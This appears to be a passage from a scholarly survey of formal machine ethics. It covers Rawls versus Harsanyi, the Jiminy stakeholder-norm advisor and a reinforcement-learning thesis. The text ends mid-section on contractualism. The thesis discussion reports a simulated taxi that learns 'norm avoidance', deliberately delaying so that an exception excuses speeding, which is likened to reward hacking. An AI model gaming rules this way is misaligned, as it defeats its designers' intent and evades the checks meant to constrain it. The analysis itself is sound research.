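In every row, T1, T2 and T3 are Pareto optimal, and T3 is the only Pareto improvement on T0. The Pareto relations depend only on how each agent ranks the theories, and no change in the table affects those rankings. This reliance on rankings alone is the main attraction of the Pareto criterion, but it is also why the criterion leaves so much undecided.

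Choosing by total utility and choosing by maximin require different comparisons between people. To add utilities, we have to know how a gain for one person compares with a gain for another, but not who is better off overall, so adding 2 to all of agent 3's utilities doesn't change which total is highest. For maximin, we have to know who is worse off than whom, and adding 2 to her utilities changes that.

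*Can the Maximin Principle Serve as a Basis for Morality*, Harsanyi's (1975) critique of Rawls, gives the most confident defence of such comparisons. He points out that people make them constantly, for example when deciding which friend needs their time more urgently. To judge whether a diet rich in fish is fair to the students in a dormitory, you have to consider how much they like fish, not your own taste. He also argues on theoretical grounds that the same basic psychological laws govern everyone's preferences. If I had your biology and your life history, I would presumably have your utility function too. Comparing your utility with mine therefore means comparing my present utility with the utility I would have in your place, with your past. Harsanyi admits that such comparisons are often mistaken, because we know too little about psychology and about one another, but he thinks many other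 practical judgments have the same weakness.

This is a good reply to anyone who thinks the comparisons are meaningless, but it is less clear that it supplies a scale for making them. Even if I would want what you want had I lived your life, that doesn't establish how strong those wants would be in units of my present ones. The argument also relies on a psychology that human beings share. Two software agents whose designers wrote their utility functions separately have no such common psychology, so someone has to set the exchange rate between their utilities. In the tax example, whoever sets the rate for agent 3 can decide between T2 and T3.

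A designer might try to avoid this by stretching everyone's utilities to the same range, as in the last row of the table. Rawls criticised methods of this sort for needing arbitrary moral assumptions, and Harsanyi agrees with him about that, while denying that his own theory is affected. In the example, agent 1 has only one unit at stake between his best and worst theories, and agent 3 has five. Rescaling gives the two ranges equal weight, which amounts to a substantial moral decision in agent 1's favour. (Agents who report their own utilities also have a reason to exaggerate them.)

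### Harsanyi and Rawls on maximin

If Harsanyi had to choose between T1, T2 and T3 without knowing which of the three agents he was, he would assign a probability of 1/3 to being each of them and maximise expected utility. His expected utility would be 8/3 under T1, 2 under T2 and 7/3 under T3, so he would choose T1. For a fixed number of people, the theory with the highest average utility also has the highest total, so his argument supports the utility-maximising choice function. Someone who follows maximin considers only the worst position under each theory, as though certain to occupy it, and chooses T2.

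Harsanyi thinks maximin is an irrational rule for choosing under uncertainty. In his example, you live in New York and have two job offers, a tedious and badly paid one in New York and an excellent one in Chicago. To take the Chicago job you have to fly, with a tiny chance that the plane will crash. Maximin ranks options by their worst outcomes, and dying in a crash is worse than having a poor job. You would therefore have to stay in New York, however safe the flight and however good the Chicago job, and by the same reasoning you could never cross a street.

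He also gives cases in which maximin seems morally wrong. In one, a doctor has enough antibiotic for only one of two patients with pneumonia. One is otherwise healthy and would recover fully, and the other has terminal cancer and would gain a few months. Under Rawls's principle, the doctor should treat the patient with cancer because he is worse off. The worst-off person's priority is also absolute, so the slightest benefit to that person outweighs any loss to everyone else, as long as nobody falls below that person's level.

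Rawls argued that the parties behind the veil should not rely on probabilities, because they have no evidence for them. Harsanyi replies that they cannot avoid using them. Suppose someone offers you either $100 if a candidate wins an election or $100 if she loses. Whichever bet you take, you have in effect judged that result at least as likely as the other. Likewise, a person who follows maximin acts as if she were almost certain to end up in the worst position, and Harsanyi sees no justification for such a high probability. According to *The Difference Principle Would Not Be Chosen behind the Veil of Ignorance*, much of the later discussion is about whether Rawls can plausibly deny the parties these probabilities.

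The betting argument shows that we can describe a choice in terms of probabilities, but not that the probabilities should be equal. Harsanyi justifies equal probabilities by a principle of indifference, and adds that they can also express a purely moral principle, that everyone's interests deserve the same weight at the outset. On that reading, the disagreement is no longer about rational choice, and Moehler (2018), in *The Rawls-Harsanyi dispute*, takes this view of the whole debate. He argues that Rawls's model represents autonomy, reciprocity and impartiality, that Harsanyi's represents an ideal of impersonality, and that neither has made a technical error in decision theory. If he is right, a designer cannot use a theorem to decide which choice function to use.

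Rawls answered the examples in 1974, in a passage that Harsanyi quotes in a postscript. "Maximin is a macro not a micro principle," he wrote, and he did not mean it to tell a doctor how to treat patients. Harsanyi calls this a "singularly inept defense" because the examples are easy to enlarge. A country also has to decide whether its scarce medical staff should give priority to the patients who would benefit most or to the most hopelessly ill, and Harsanyi asks what number of people could mark the boundary between macro and micro morality. This reply works if Rawls meant the number of people affected. It is less effective if he meant the difference between designing institutions and making decisions within them, although the medical staff example still has some force because a health service is an institution.

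In *Some Reasons for the Maximin Criterion*, Rawls (1974) also separates the maximin criterion of equity from the maximin rule for choice under uncertainty. He calls them "two very different things" and offers reasons for the equity criterion that do not depend on the rule. This answers the example of the flight to Chicago, where one person gambles with her own life and no question of fairness arises, but it does not answer the antibiotic example.

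Rawls's later defence relies less on caution. He argued that his principles guarantee everyone a satisfactory minimum and equal basic liberties, while the principle of utility might allow a society to restrict a small minority's religious freedom to benefit a large majority. People must also be able to keep the agreement they make. Because they have no second chance, they cannot in good faith accept principles they would find intolerable if things turned out badly for them.

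Little of this applies to a dialogue between agents with utility vectors. The agents do get a second chance, since anyone can propose another theory in the next round. The framework also gives liberties no special status. A theory that restricts someone's religion has a lower utility for that person, but a utility-maximising choice function can still select it if others gain enough. To protect a liberty in Rawls's sense, a designer would have to exclude the theories that violate it before the agents start proposing.

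The two sides come closest on taxation. Harsanyi accepts maximin as a useful approximation for working out the best income tax, partly because it needs few detailed comparisons of utility between people. It needs few when the same people are worst off under every policy. If agent 3 were worst off under all three proposals, only her ranking would matter, and changing her scale would make no difference as long as she stayed worst off. In the tax example, the maximin choice is so sensitive to scale because the evader is worst off under T1, the poor agent is worst off under T3, and all three are equally well off under T2.

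### What the agents decide

In this framework, the agents decide which theories to propose, and they end the dialogue by making no more proposals. The utilities and the choice function, which the agents do not control, determine everything else.

The agents do not argue with one another, either. Arguments within each theory determine what follows from its rules, but no agent can give a reason for preferring one theory to another or challenge the number that another agent attaches to it. In the heart medicine deliberation, the patient questioned the nurse's claim and she withdrew it, but the three agents in the tax example cannot question each other in this way. If agent 1 thinks a severe penalty would be worse for agent 2's family than the table shows, he cannot say so.

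The agents narrow the search for the best theory by proposing a few candidates. If the utilities of every possible theory were known, a computer could find the best one without dialogue. Governatori and colleagues rightly reject this brute-force approach as inefficient, since a theory with 30 rules has more than a billion subsets of rules, even before considering how the rules are ranked. However, the guarantees cover only the candidates that the agents propose. If nobody thinks of T1, or the poor agent lacks the means to formulate it, the utility-maximising choice among the remaining proposals is the amnesty.

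The agents could also select the choice function. In the tax example, agent 3 would want the utility-maximising function, because it gives her 6. Agents 1 and 2 would want the function that permits only Pareto improvements, because it gives each of them 3. A majority vote on the function would therefore produce the amnesty. Once the agents can see the proposals and the utilities, a dispute about the choice function is the same as the dispute about the theories. Settling it by another dialogue would require another choice function.

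The agents could instead adopt a rule before anyone has made a proposal, when they know less about whom it would favour. But not knowing the outcome does not guarantee agreement, as the dispute between Rawls and Harsanyi illustrates, and at some point the designer still has to decide how the agents adopt the rule.

A more modest use of the framework needs no single choice function. Governatori and colleagues mention that it lets people compare ethical criteria. Someone could run the same proposals through all the choice functions and give the agents the results. The three taxpayers would learn that T1 has the highest total, that it leaves the evader with nothing, and that the amnesty is the only change that leaves nobody worse off. To decide whether the poor agent's gain justifies the evader's loss, they would still need a dialogue in which they can give reasons.

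## Reaching one recommendation from several stakeholders' norms

The three taxpayers were choosing rules for a whole society and could keep proposing theories as long as they liked. A device in someone's home has to act at once, using norms that its stakeholders wrote separately and may never have compared. The Jiminy advisor has to turn these norms into one recommendation.

Liao and colleagues describe a very simple version of the advisor, in which each stakeholder fills in a table. The rows are situations, and the columns are possible decisions, such as alerting the authorities, the household or nobody. Anyone can fill in such a table, but it has to stay short. One conditional norm can cover many rows, so the advisor stores norms instead.

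When the device has to choose, the advisor first checks whether the facts meet the condition of any norm. If no norm applies, the device follows its ordinary program. If at least one applies and every stakeholder's norms support the same option, the advisor returns it. For example, when sensors in a hospital detect smoke, everyone's norms may support sounding the fire alarm. The advisor compares arguments only when the norms conflict.

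### The smart speaker

In the main example, a smart speaker collects data about its users, and the data point to an event that could kill many people. The manufacturer is registered in Norway. The stakeholders are the law, the user and the manufacturer, and each supplies two norms. Together with the facts, the norms give six arguments:

| Argument | Whose norms | Reason | Conclusion |
|---|---|---|---|
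| A1 | Law | The manufacturer made the speaker. | Comply with the law |
| A2 | User | The speaker collects user data. | Protect privacy |
| A3 | User | The data reveal a grave danger to society. | Report the threat |
| A4 | Manufacturer | The manufacturer is registered in Norway. | It is doing business legally there |
| A5 | Manufacturer | The data reveal a grave danger to society. | Collect data without permission |
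| A6 | Manufacturer and law | The manufacturer is doing business legally in Norway. | Comply with the GDPR |

A4 is an institutional fact, and the other five conclusions are obligations. A6 needs norms from two stakeholders. The law's norm about the GDPR (the European Union's data protection law) applies only to companies doing business legally in Norway, and only the manufacturer has a norm about what counts as doing business legally there.

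The software does not work out from their meaning which conclusions conflict. Somebody has to list the conflicts beforehand, and all the stakeholders share the list:

- "Protect privacy" and "comply with the law" attack each other.
- "Protect privacy" and "collect data without permission" attack each other.
- "Comply with the GDPR" and "collect data without permission" attack each other.
- "Collect data without permission" attacks "comply with the law", but not the reverse.
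- "Protect privacy" attacks "report the threat", but not the reverse.

Each of these attacks is between two obligations. No obligation outranks another merely because of its kind, so every attack counts as a defeat until someone ranks the stakeholders.

### The four levels

The advisor looks for a dilemma at up to four levels. A level has a dilemma if its extensions contain conflicting obligations. If there is no dilemma, the advisor can recommend all the obligations in the extensions. In the table, an arrow means "defeats", and a double arrow means that the arguments defeat each other. The table leaves out the plain facts, which belong to every extension.

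| Level | Defeats | Preferred extensions | Obligations |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Each stakeholder separately | A2 → A3 | Law: {A1}. User: {A2}. Manufacturer: {A4, A5} | Law: comply with the law. User: protect privacy. Manufacturer: collect data |
| 2. Pooled arguments | A1 ↔ A2, A2 ↔ A5, A5 → A1, A2 → A3 | {A3, A4, A5} and {A2, A4} | Collect data and report, or protect privacy |
| 3. Pooled norms | The same, and A5 ↔ A6 | {A1, A3, A4, A6}, {A3, A4, A5} and {A2, A4, A6} | Law, report and GDPR, or collect data and report, or GDPR and protect privacy |
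| 4. Ranked stakeholders | A1 → A2, A1 → A5, A6 → A5, A2 ↔ A5, A2 → A3 | {A1, A3, A4, A6} | Law, report and GDPR |

At the first level, the user has her own conflict between privacy and reporting. Privacy wins because the list includes an attack from privacy on reporting but none in the other direction. The three stakeholders then want different things, and each pair disagrees.

At the second level, the advisor puts everyone's arguments in one graph. The obligation to comply with the law now disappears from both extensions. A5 defeats A1, and A1 does not defeat A5. The only argument that could defend A1 is A2, which conflicts with A1 itself. The speaker is left with two options: collect data without permission and report the threat, or protect privacy. (A summary list in the paper omits A2's defeat of A5, but the text of the same example includes it. The omission would matter, because with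 no attacker A5 would win outright and there would be no dilemma.)

The grounded extension would contain no obligation at this level. A4 is included because it has no attacker, but it doesn't defend any other argument, and each of the others has an attacker that no accepted argument defeats. The grounded extension is unique and its obligations never conflict, so by the advisor's own test, pooling the arguments would always remove the dilemma, sometimes by removing every obligation. An advisor that used the grounded extension and stopped as soon as a level produced no dilemma would never go past the second level.

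At the third level, the advisor pools the norms themselves, so that an argument can combine norms from different stakeholders. A6 first appears here. It defeats A5, which had kept A1 out, so A1 returns. The result is three extensions and five pairs of conflicting obligations, compared with two pairs at the second level. One of these conflicts, between complying with the GDPR and collecting data without permission, is new. Two others had gone away after the first level and now return. Liao and colleagues acknowledge that pooling the norms makes matters worse here.

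In a variant of the example, the law's norm about the GDPR is replaced by a permission for companies doing business legally in Norway to leave their users' privacy unprotected. Nothing changes at the first two levels. At the third, the permission defeats A2, because permissions take priority over obligations, and only one extension remains. According to Liao and colleagues, the permission also defeats A5, and the speaker should comply with the law and report the threat.

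The defeat of A5 is questionable. It follows from the listed conflicts if the permission's conclusion is "comply with the law", which is listed as an opposite of protecting privacy. But if the conclusion is "do not protect privacy", nothing defeats A5, and A5 defeats A1. The speaker should then collect data without permission and report the threat. Both readings remove the dilemmas, but they lead to different conclusions about whether the speaker should comply with the law.

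### Ranking the stakeholders

At the fourth level, the advisor uses norms that rank the stakeholders by context. The example has three of them:

- If the device collects user data, the law outranks the manufacturer.
- If there is a grave danger, the law outranks the user.
- If there is no grave danger, the user outranks the law.

The first two apply to the speaker. A2 can no longer defeat A1, because the user ranks below the law. A5's attack on A1 fails as well, and in this system an attack from a lower-ranked argument rebounds, so A1 now defeats A5. A6 also prevails over A5. Both rely on the manufacturer, but A6 has the law behind it too. A1, A4 and A6 are then free of attackers, and A2 and A5 are out. With A2 gone, nothing attacks A3. The advisor tells the speaker to comply with the law, report the threat and comply with the GDPR. (With this ranking in place, the grounded extension gives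 the same answer.)

A ranking norm can depend on a fact that the stakeholders dispute. Suppose the law outranks the household whenever a remark counts as life-threatening. A legal norm classifies a remark that way, but a household norm defeats the classification. The law's higher rank could restore the classification, but the law has that rank only if the classification stands. To block this circularity, Liao and colleagues require the classifications and rankings to form an acceptable set on their own, before the ranking takes effect.

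### Obeying the GDPR without protecting privacy

The speaker's instructions look odd because it must obey the GDPR, a law meant to protect personal data, but must not protect its user's privacy. This comes from the list of conflicts, which includes a general conflict between privacy and complying with the law, but none between privacy and the GDPR or between the GDPR and reporting a threat. The last omission is reasonable, since data protection law allows some disclosures. The general conflict between privacy and the law is harder to defend, since the GDPR is itself a law.

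Deleting that entry from the list reverses the advice on whether to warn anybody about an event that could kill many people. This result is not in the paper, but it comes from applying the paper's definitions to the fourth level again with the same norms and ranking. A1 and A6 still defeat A5, but A1 no longer defeats A2, so A2 is accepted and defeats A3. The speaker should now comply with the law, comply with the GDPR, protect privacy and leave the threat unreported.

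The same entry causes a problem when the speaker has established that there is no threat. A3 and A5 then no longer apply, the third ranking norm puts the user above the law, and A2 defeats A1. The resulting recommendation is to protect privacy and comply with the GDPR, but it omits the general obligation to comply with the law. If the speaker cannot tell whether there is a threat, no norm ranks the law against the user, and the dilemma between them remains.

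Liao and colleagues call their results "moral agreements", but two of the three final obligations were not among the conclusions that any stakeholder accepted alone. One was to report the threat. Nothing in the law's norms requires the speaker to do this, and although the user has a norm that does, the user's norms taken separately put privacy first. The other was to comply with the GDPR, which no stakeholder could derive alone because none had both of the norms it needs. This may be a benefit of pooling, as when people in a deliberation find an option that none of them had in mind. But a ranking settled the outcome here, and the stakeholders do not get to review or endorse it.

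### Who writes the ranking

In 2018, Liao and colleagues broke ties by ranking values rather than stakeholders. This could still leave a tie in the smart-home example, because one method in effect compared only each side's least important value, and both sides had appealed to health, the lowest-ranked value.

The later version drops the values. Liao and colleagues do not want to build in a general ranking of stakeholders or values, because people may never agree on one. They compare stakeholders to sovereign countries, none of which ranks above the others, though lawyers must still decide which country's law governs a cross-border inheritance. A ranking that depends on context is easier to accept than a general one. For example, most people would let the law override the household when lives are at risk, but not on every matter.

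Unlike countries, which each have their own rules for cross-border cases, the advisor has a single set for everybody, as the paper points out. Somebody has to write that set, but Liao and colleagues assume that it is given. They see the ranking as a second safeguard against stakeholders who slip biased norms into the system, the first being that everyone can inspect everyone else's norms. But if the manufacturer writes the ranking, it becomes the easiest place to put the bias. A norm that ranked the manufacturer first "in technical matters" would look harmless but could decide many cases.

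The list of conflicts deserves the same scrutiny, because in the smart-speaker example it affected the result as much as the ranking did. Stakeholders are unlikely to ask for a say when an engineer draws up the list, since it looks like a technical question about what words mean.

Even a complete ranking may not produce a single recommendation. If dilemmas remain after the fourth level, the advisor can leave every action open and let the device choose, or it can pass on the obligations from a largest group of extensions that do not conflict. There may be several such groups, and Liao and colleagues give no general rule for choosing among them because the choice may depend on the device and the situation.

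### Unforeseen situations and limited time

The advisor can handle only situations that the stakeholders anticipated. Liao and colleagues reply that people have the same limitation. We sometimes realise only afterwards that we did something wrong, and legislators cannot foresee every danger. Lawyers interpret the law, and legislators amend it when a new threat appears. Stakeholders can likewise amend their norms.

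This answers the complaint that the norms are incomplete, but the advisor also has trouble detecting the gaps. If no norm applies, its opening test classes the situation as morally neutral, and the device continues its ordinary program. A person with no rule for a case may still feel uneasy and ask somebody, but the device gives no sign that anything is wrong. The stakeholders may therefore not learn that the norms need amending until after the harm is done.

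The other difficulty is time, because each level adds arguments or defeats to the one before, and the number of candidate extensions grows exponentially. For a self-driving car, Liao and colleagues suggest an "anytime" procedure, which starts at the first level and moves up until a deadline. The car could also consider only the decisions its most pressing norms concern. Where time matters less, the stakeholders could instead agree to accept the first level that has no dilemma. The advisor would then rank the stakeholders only when it had to, and would be less likely to combine one party's norms with its rivals' judgements.

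An anytime procedure is useful if stopping it early still gives an answer, even a worse one. The smart speaker would have no recommendation before the fourth level. The second level would leave it with two sets of obligations to choose between, and the third with three. Liao and colleagues expect higher levels to give better recommendations in general, but they leave it to future work to identify the conditions under which a given level resolves every dilemma.

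### Explaining a recommendation

If the user finds out that the speaker has reported her data and asks why it did not keep them private, Liao and colleagues want the advisor to be able to answer. They draw on research by Miller, who found that people usually want to know why one thing happened rather than another, and expect one or two causes rather than all of them. A good explanation also accounts for what the listener already knows.

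The advisor can construct its answer from the graph:

- The speaker reported the threat because the data revealed a grave danger, and one of the user's own norms says that devices should report such dangers.
- The only argument against reporting was that the speaker should protect her privacy.
- That argument lost to the argument for complying with the law.
- It could not defeat the legal argument in return, because the law outranks the user when there is a grave danger.

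She can challenge any of these steps. She might deny there was a danger, say she never meant her norm about reporting to cover her own conversations, or object to the ranking. If the advisor found a dilemma at an earlier level, it can also show her which options were rejected and why.

The advisor can explain its recommendation, which is an advantage over a system that returns only a verdict. Liao and colleagues note that the GDPR gives people affected by automated decisions a right to meaningful information about the logic involved. In their view, a formal proof that the software behaves correctly may satisfy a regulator but explains little to most users. The advisor's explanation consists of the steps that produced the recommendation, so it is not a justification made up afterwards.

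However, if the user asks why complying with the law conflicts with protecting her privacy, the advisor can only point to the list. No argument in the graph supports the list's entries, so she has nothing to attack. The paper also doesn't test whether users understand such explanations or find them convincing. A graph with hundreds of arguments would need heavy editing before anyone could read it.

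### Governor or advisor

One role the component can play in a device is that of a governor, which controls an agent that has no moral reasoning of its own. The agent's planner proposes actions, and the governor rules out those that the stakeholders' norms do not support. The roboticist Ronald Arkin had already proposed an "ethical governor" for robots. In his design, a single party assesses the actions, whereas the Jiminy governor applies an agreement among several stakeholders.

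As an advisor, the Jiminy works with an agent that already reasons about right and wrong and may have learned its own moral theory. The stakeholders can't be sure what such an agent will come to regard as moral, so they may not want to leave every decision to it. Liao and colleagues describe two arrangements. In one, the Jiminy acts as a governor for certain kinds of decisions, which the agent hands over to it. In the other, the agent's moral reasoning becomes one more stakeholder, with its own norms, and the Jiminy weighs these with everyone else's.

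Treating the agent as a stakeholder comes closest to letting a machine take part in a moral dialogue in its own right, since the machine would contribute norms that nobody else had given it. Liao and colleagues leave open how the agent would express its views as norms and where it would rank. "Advisor" is a slightly misleading name for either arrangement, because in the situations they cover the Jiminy still constrains what the agent may do.

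Liao and colleagues also raise the possibility of an "off" switch that lets users disengage the Jiminy so that it no longer constrains the agent's actions. The switch protects users if the system goes wrong, but it also lets whoever controls it overrule all the other stakeholders. In the smart home, a teenager with access to the switch could settle whether to involve the police before the sensors detected anything.

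### Training an agent to follow the norms

*What if Pinocchio Were a Reinforcement Learning Agent*, Benoît Alcaraz's doctoral thesis at the University of Luxembourg, combines this architecture with reinforcement learning, in which software learns by trial and error from numerical rewards. Leendert van der Torre, one of the Jiminy's designers, supervised the thesis, but it describes three weaknesses in the original. The Jiminy needs a lot of computation while the device is running. It approves actions before their outcomes are known, so it cannot learn from the consequences. It may also avoid a small violation now and make a worse one inevitable later.

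Alcaraz also objects to making the norms public. Liao and colleagues count public scrutiny as a benefit, but a manufacturer may not want to reveal how its product works or what it has agreed with other companies. Opponents could also use a stakeholder's own statements against it. Stakeholders who expect this may supply as little as possible, which would leave the advisor with poor material.

The thesis calls its system π-NoCCHIO (π is the usual symbol for a policy, the rule by which a trained agent chooses its actions). During training, the system works as follows:

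1. The agent acts, and software turns the resulting situation into a list of facts.
2. For each norm whose condition is met, the system checks whether the agent has complied.
3. The stakeholders' avatars supply arguments about whether an exception to the norm applies.
4. If the agent has not complied and the norm survives in the grounded extension, the agent receives a violation signal of −1.

The avatars therefore now argue about whether a given norm was in force, rather than about what to do. For example, one norm forbids stopping on the road. The taxi company's avatar argues that taxis are exempt, and the law enforcement avatar replies that there is a parking spot nearby, which puts the norm back in force. A fixed ranking of stakeholders can break a deadlock. If the deadlock remains, the system resolves it in the agent's favour by counting no violation.

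The agent learns two estimates for every action, the reward it can expect and the number of violations it can expect. It first keeps only the actions with the fewest expected violations and then picks the one with the highest reward. Suppose a self-driving taxi has spotted a customer on a city road with a speed limit of 50 km/h and a parking spot nearby:

| Action | Expected reward | Expected violations |
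|---|---|---|
| Stop on the road | 100 | 1 |
| Drive on at 30 km/h | 40 | 0 |
| Drive on at 50 km/h | 60 | 0 |
| Drive on at 70 km/h | 80 | 1 |

The taxi continues at 50 km/h. The thesis keeps the two estimates separate because, if violations only reduced the reward, a large enough reward could make any violation worthwhile.

A second version of the agent accepts extra expected violations, up to a small margin, in return for a higher reward. With a margin of 0.3, it would prefer an action with a reward of 15 and 0.2 expected violations to one with a reward of 10 and none. This makes the agent less rigid, but the margin applies to each decision separately, so tolerated violations can add up over a long journey.

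Alcaraz tested both versions on a simulated taxi in a ten-by-ten grid. The taxi could move in four directions at two speeds. Three norms prohibited driving on the pavement, speeding and stopping on the road. The taxi company and law enforcement supplied the arguments. Training in the first two environments took two million steps, or about ten minutes on an ordinary computer.

| Environment | What it tested | Result |
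|---|---|---|
| Taxi-A | The basic task | Reward of 77, with 79 the most possible without a violation |
| Taxi-B | No penalty for waiting before a pickup | Reward of 140.5, the maximum, with no violations |
| Taxi-C | A 10% chance that someone enforces the speed limit despite an exception | The taxi learned to comply |
| Taxi-D | A tempting shortcut across the pavement | The strict version avoided it. The tolerant version took it, gaining reward at the cost of one violation |

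The taxi missed two points in Taxi-A because it could not detect when morning was about to end, which affected whether it could stop on the road. The argumentation itself need not be slow, since computing a grounded extension for a graph with 2,000 arguments and 13,000 attacks took 6 milliseconds on average.

These results show that an agent can learn norms with exceptions from this kind of signal, but they provide much less evidence about disagreement among stakeholders. The ranking of stakeholders had no effect because none of the argument graphs in the tests contains two arguments that attack each other. The taxi could also do its job without breaking any norm, so it never faced a moral dilemma. The tests compared only two versions of the same agent, so they do not show that either does better than the original Jiminy.

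After training, the designers can remove the avatars from the taxi. This keeps the stakeholders' norms private, and investigators can reconnect the avatars after an accident to find out which norms were in force. But without the avatars, a passenger who asks why the taxi drove past her can get only two numbers for each action, not the explanation that Liao and colleagues wanted users to have. Amending a norm also becomes harder, because the agent would have to train again. An operator can switch certain existing norms on or off in a deployed taxi, though the thesis warns that an intruder might do the same.

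The thesis adds an algorithm that extracts exceptions from data about behaviour, to reduce the work of writing them by hand. People still have to identify the norms first.

The taxi in Taxi-B also learned to wait until evening and then drive fast, which nobody had intended. Waiting before a pickup carried no penalty, and the taxi company's avatar counted a taxi carrying a passenger in the evening as late and treated lateness as an excuse for speeding. The exception applied, so the taxi committed no violation. Few people would accept this excuse from a driver who had chosen to wait, but the avatars had no argument about who had caused the delay. Alcaraz calls the taxi's behavior "norm avoidance" and compares it to reward hacking, in which an agent scores well without doing what its designers wanted. He doubts that more careful drafting would prevent it, since serious design flaws have often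 gone unnoticed in computing, and he devotes a later chapter to limiting it during training.

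## Weighing people's values and objections

When the Jiminy ranks stakeholders, an argument wins or loses depending on whose norms it rests on. Another way to break a deadlock is to consider which value each argument promotes. Parents and police may accept the same facts and agree that privacy and safety are both good, but still disagree about reporting a teenager because the parents care more about privacy and the police care more about safety.

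In 2003 the computer scientist Trevor Bench-Capon built this idea into formal argumentation in *Persuasion in Practical Argument Using Value-based Argumentation Frameworks*. He drew on Chaïm Perelman, a theorist of legal argument, who held that people always argue to an audience and that different audiences can reasonably accept different arguments.

### Arguments and audiences

Bench-Capon starts with a Dung graph and labels each argument with the value it promotes. An audience is a ranking of those values, and it determines which attacks succeed:

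A defeats B for an audience if A attacks B and the audience does not rank B's value above A's.

An attack therefore succeeds if both arguments promote the same value, or if the audience has no preference between their values.

Suppose one person argues for higher taxes because they promote equality, and another argues for lower taxes because they promote enterprise. Both agree on these effects. The two arguments attack each other, so a plain Dung graph gives no reason to choose one over the other. For an audience that ranks equality above enterprise, the attack on the argument for higher taxes fails, and that argument wins. The result is reversed for an audience with the opposite ranking.

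Choosing an audience, meaning a ranking of values, resolves most deadlocks. Bench-Capon proves that each audience has exactly one non-empty preferred extension unless some cycle of attacks consists entirely of arguments for the same value. In any other cycle, at least one argument attacks another whose value ranks higher. That attack fails, which breaks the cycle. But if a counsellor has one free hour and two clients whose lives are at risk, both duties serve the same value, so ranking values won't help her choose.

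His longer example comes from legal theory. Hal, a diabetic, loses his insulin in an accident. He enters the house of Carla, another diabetic, while she is out and takes some of her insulin to save his life. The questions are whether Hal was justified and whether he must compensate Carla.

| Argument | Value | Attacks |
|---|---|---|
| Necessity: Hal may use another person's property to save his life. | Life | None |
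| Property: It is wrong to infringe Carla's property rights. | Property | Necessity |
| Compensation: If Hal pays, he has not infringed her rights. | Property | Property, Danger |
| Poverty: Nobody should die because they are too poor to pay, so payment cannot be a condition. | Life | Compensation |
| Danger: Hal is putting Carla's life at risk. | Life | Necessity |
| Supply: Carla has plenty of insulin. | Fact | Danger |

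As in the Jiminy, facts take priority, so they outrank every value for every audience. The next table adds the arguments in stages.

| Arguments in play | Life ranked above property | Property ranked above life |
|---|---|---|
| Necessity, Property, Compensation | Justified, must pay | Justified, must pay |
| The same, with Poverty | Justified, need not pay | Justified, must pay |
| The same, with Danger | Not justified | Justified, must pay |
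| The same, with Supply | Justified, need not pay | Justified, must pay |

In the third row, surprisingly, the argument for saving Hal's life succeeds only with people who rank property above life. The only reply to Danger at that stage is Compensation, on the grounds that Carla is safe if Hal properly compensates her. People who put life first have already rejected Compensation because of Poverty. So a person's ranking of values does not by itself show which side they will take.

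In the last row, both audiences agree that Hal was justified, although they disagree about payment. Bench-Capon calls an argument "objectively acceptable" if every audience accepts it. Such an argument could still be morally wrong, since the term means only that all the rankings agree. These arguments are useful in a moral dialogue because the parties can adopt them without first agreeing on a ranking. Checking for them takes little work with two values, but five values have 120 rankings.

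### The value behind a proposal

Before anyone can rank the value behind a proposal, somebody has to identify it. Atkinson and Bench-Capon, in *Value-based Argumentation*, provide a template for this. In certain circumstances, we should perform an action, to bring about a result, which will realise a goal, which will promote a value. They apply it to a British debate about road deaths:

| Part of the template | The case for speed cameras |
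|---|---|
| Circumstances | Many motorists speed, and too many people die on the roads. |
| Action | The government should install speed cameras. |
| Result | Motorists obey the limits, fewer people die, and there is less privacy. |
| Goal | An acceptable number of road deaths |
| Value | Life |

Seventeen critical questions go with the template, and each suggests a way to attack the proposal. The main kinds are:

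- Circumstances: do many motorists really speed?
- Effects: would the action bring about the result, the goal and the value?
- Alternatives: could another action achieve the same thing?
- Side effects: would the action harm this value or another one, or rule out something else worth doing?
- Feasibility: could the government install that many cameras?
- Legitimacy: is the value one that people should promote?
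- Other people: might motorists respond differently from how the government hopes?

These questions help the parties find out what they disagree about. Evidence could settle whether cameras slow drivers down, but not a dispute between people who agree that cameras save lives yet rank life and freedom differently.

In the example, the government can also train motorists to drive better. Cameras restrict freedom, because they intrude on privacy, and training costs money. If both policies would save lives, the ranking decides between them:

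| Ranking, highest first | Policy |
|---|---|
| Budget, life, freedom | Speed cameras |
| Budget, freedom, life | Neither |
| Freedom, life, budget | Training |

Atkinson and Bench-Capon instead say that the ranking freedom, budget, life leads to training. By their own rule that must be a mistake, because budget ranks above life, so the argument about cost would defeat the argument that training saves lives. If life ranks above both freedom and budget, the arguments for cameras and training tie, because both promote life. They would then choose training, provided the money is available, because it does not affect privacy.

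Someone still has to supply the ranking of values. In persuasion, it comes from the person being persuaded, while in deliberation the parties must find one they can all accept. A ranking also doesn't account for how much of each value is at stake. An audience that ranks life above freedom has to accept any loss of privacy that might save a life, however many people lose their privacy and however small the chance of a death.

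### Principles nobody could reasonably reject

In *What We Owe to Each Other* (1998), the philosopher T. M. Scanlon proposes that an act is permissible if it is allowed by principles that no one could reasonably reject as a basis for free and informed agreement. His theory, called contractualism, doesn't need a shared ranking of values.

Whether a rejection is reasonable depends on the alternatives. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Contractualism* explains, a person cannot reasonably reject a principle merely because it burdens them. If every alternative would burden somebody else more, a reasonable person withdraws the objection. Scanlon's parties, unlike Rawls's, know who they are, and they consider other people's interests because they want to be able to justify themselves to those people.

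People can also object to a principle for reasons other than welfare. Suppose a lawn will survive if nine people in ten keep off it, and a principle lets only a privileged racial minority walk there. Someone outside that minority could reasonably reject the principle in favour of one that keeps everybody off the grass. She could object that the first principle treats her race as a reason to give her less, even though the alternative wouldn't let her onto the lawn either.

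Marcos-Vidal, Abbo and Belpaeme (2026), in *A Contractualist Argumentation Framework for Moral Decision-Making*, turn Scanlon's theory into a procedure for household robots and similar devices. They adopt his three requirements for objections:

- An objection must be personal, meaning that it concerns the interests of someone the act affects. Nobody can object that an act makes the world worse in some impersonal way.
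- It must be individual. People object on their own behalf and cannot cite the total harm to a group.
- It must be generic, so that anyone in a similar position could raise it. A man who hates his sister knowing his business has to appeal to something like privacy.

The first requirement limits what the test can cover. Scanlon thinks people have reason to relieve the pain of animals, for example, but he places that reason outside what people owe to one another.

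### The secret cigarette

Marcos-Vidal and colleagues describe a household device that has information that someone secretly smoked a cigarette. Should the device reveal this to another person, perhaps the smoker's partner, who is now talking to it?

Each person has a weight for each value, which represents how strongly they think disclosure bears on that value. Each person also has a threshold for each value, here always 2, below which a reason is too weak to raise.

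| Value | Smoker | Partner |
|---|---|---|
| Privacy | 3 | 1 |
| Autonomy | 2 | 2 |

The procedure has three steps:

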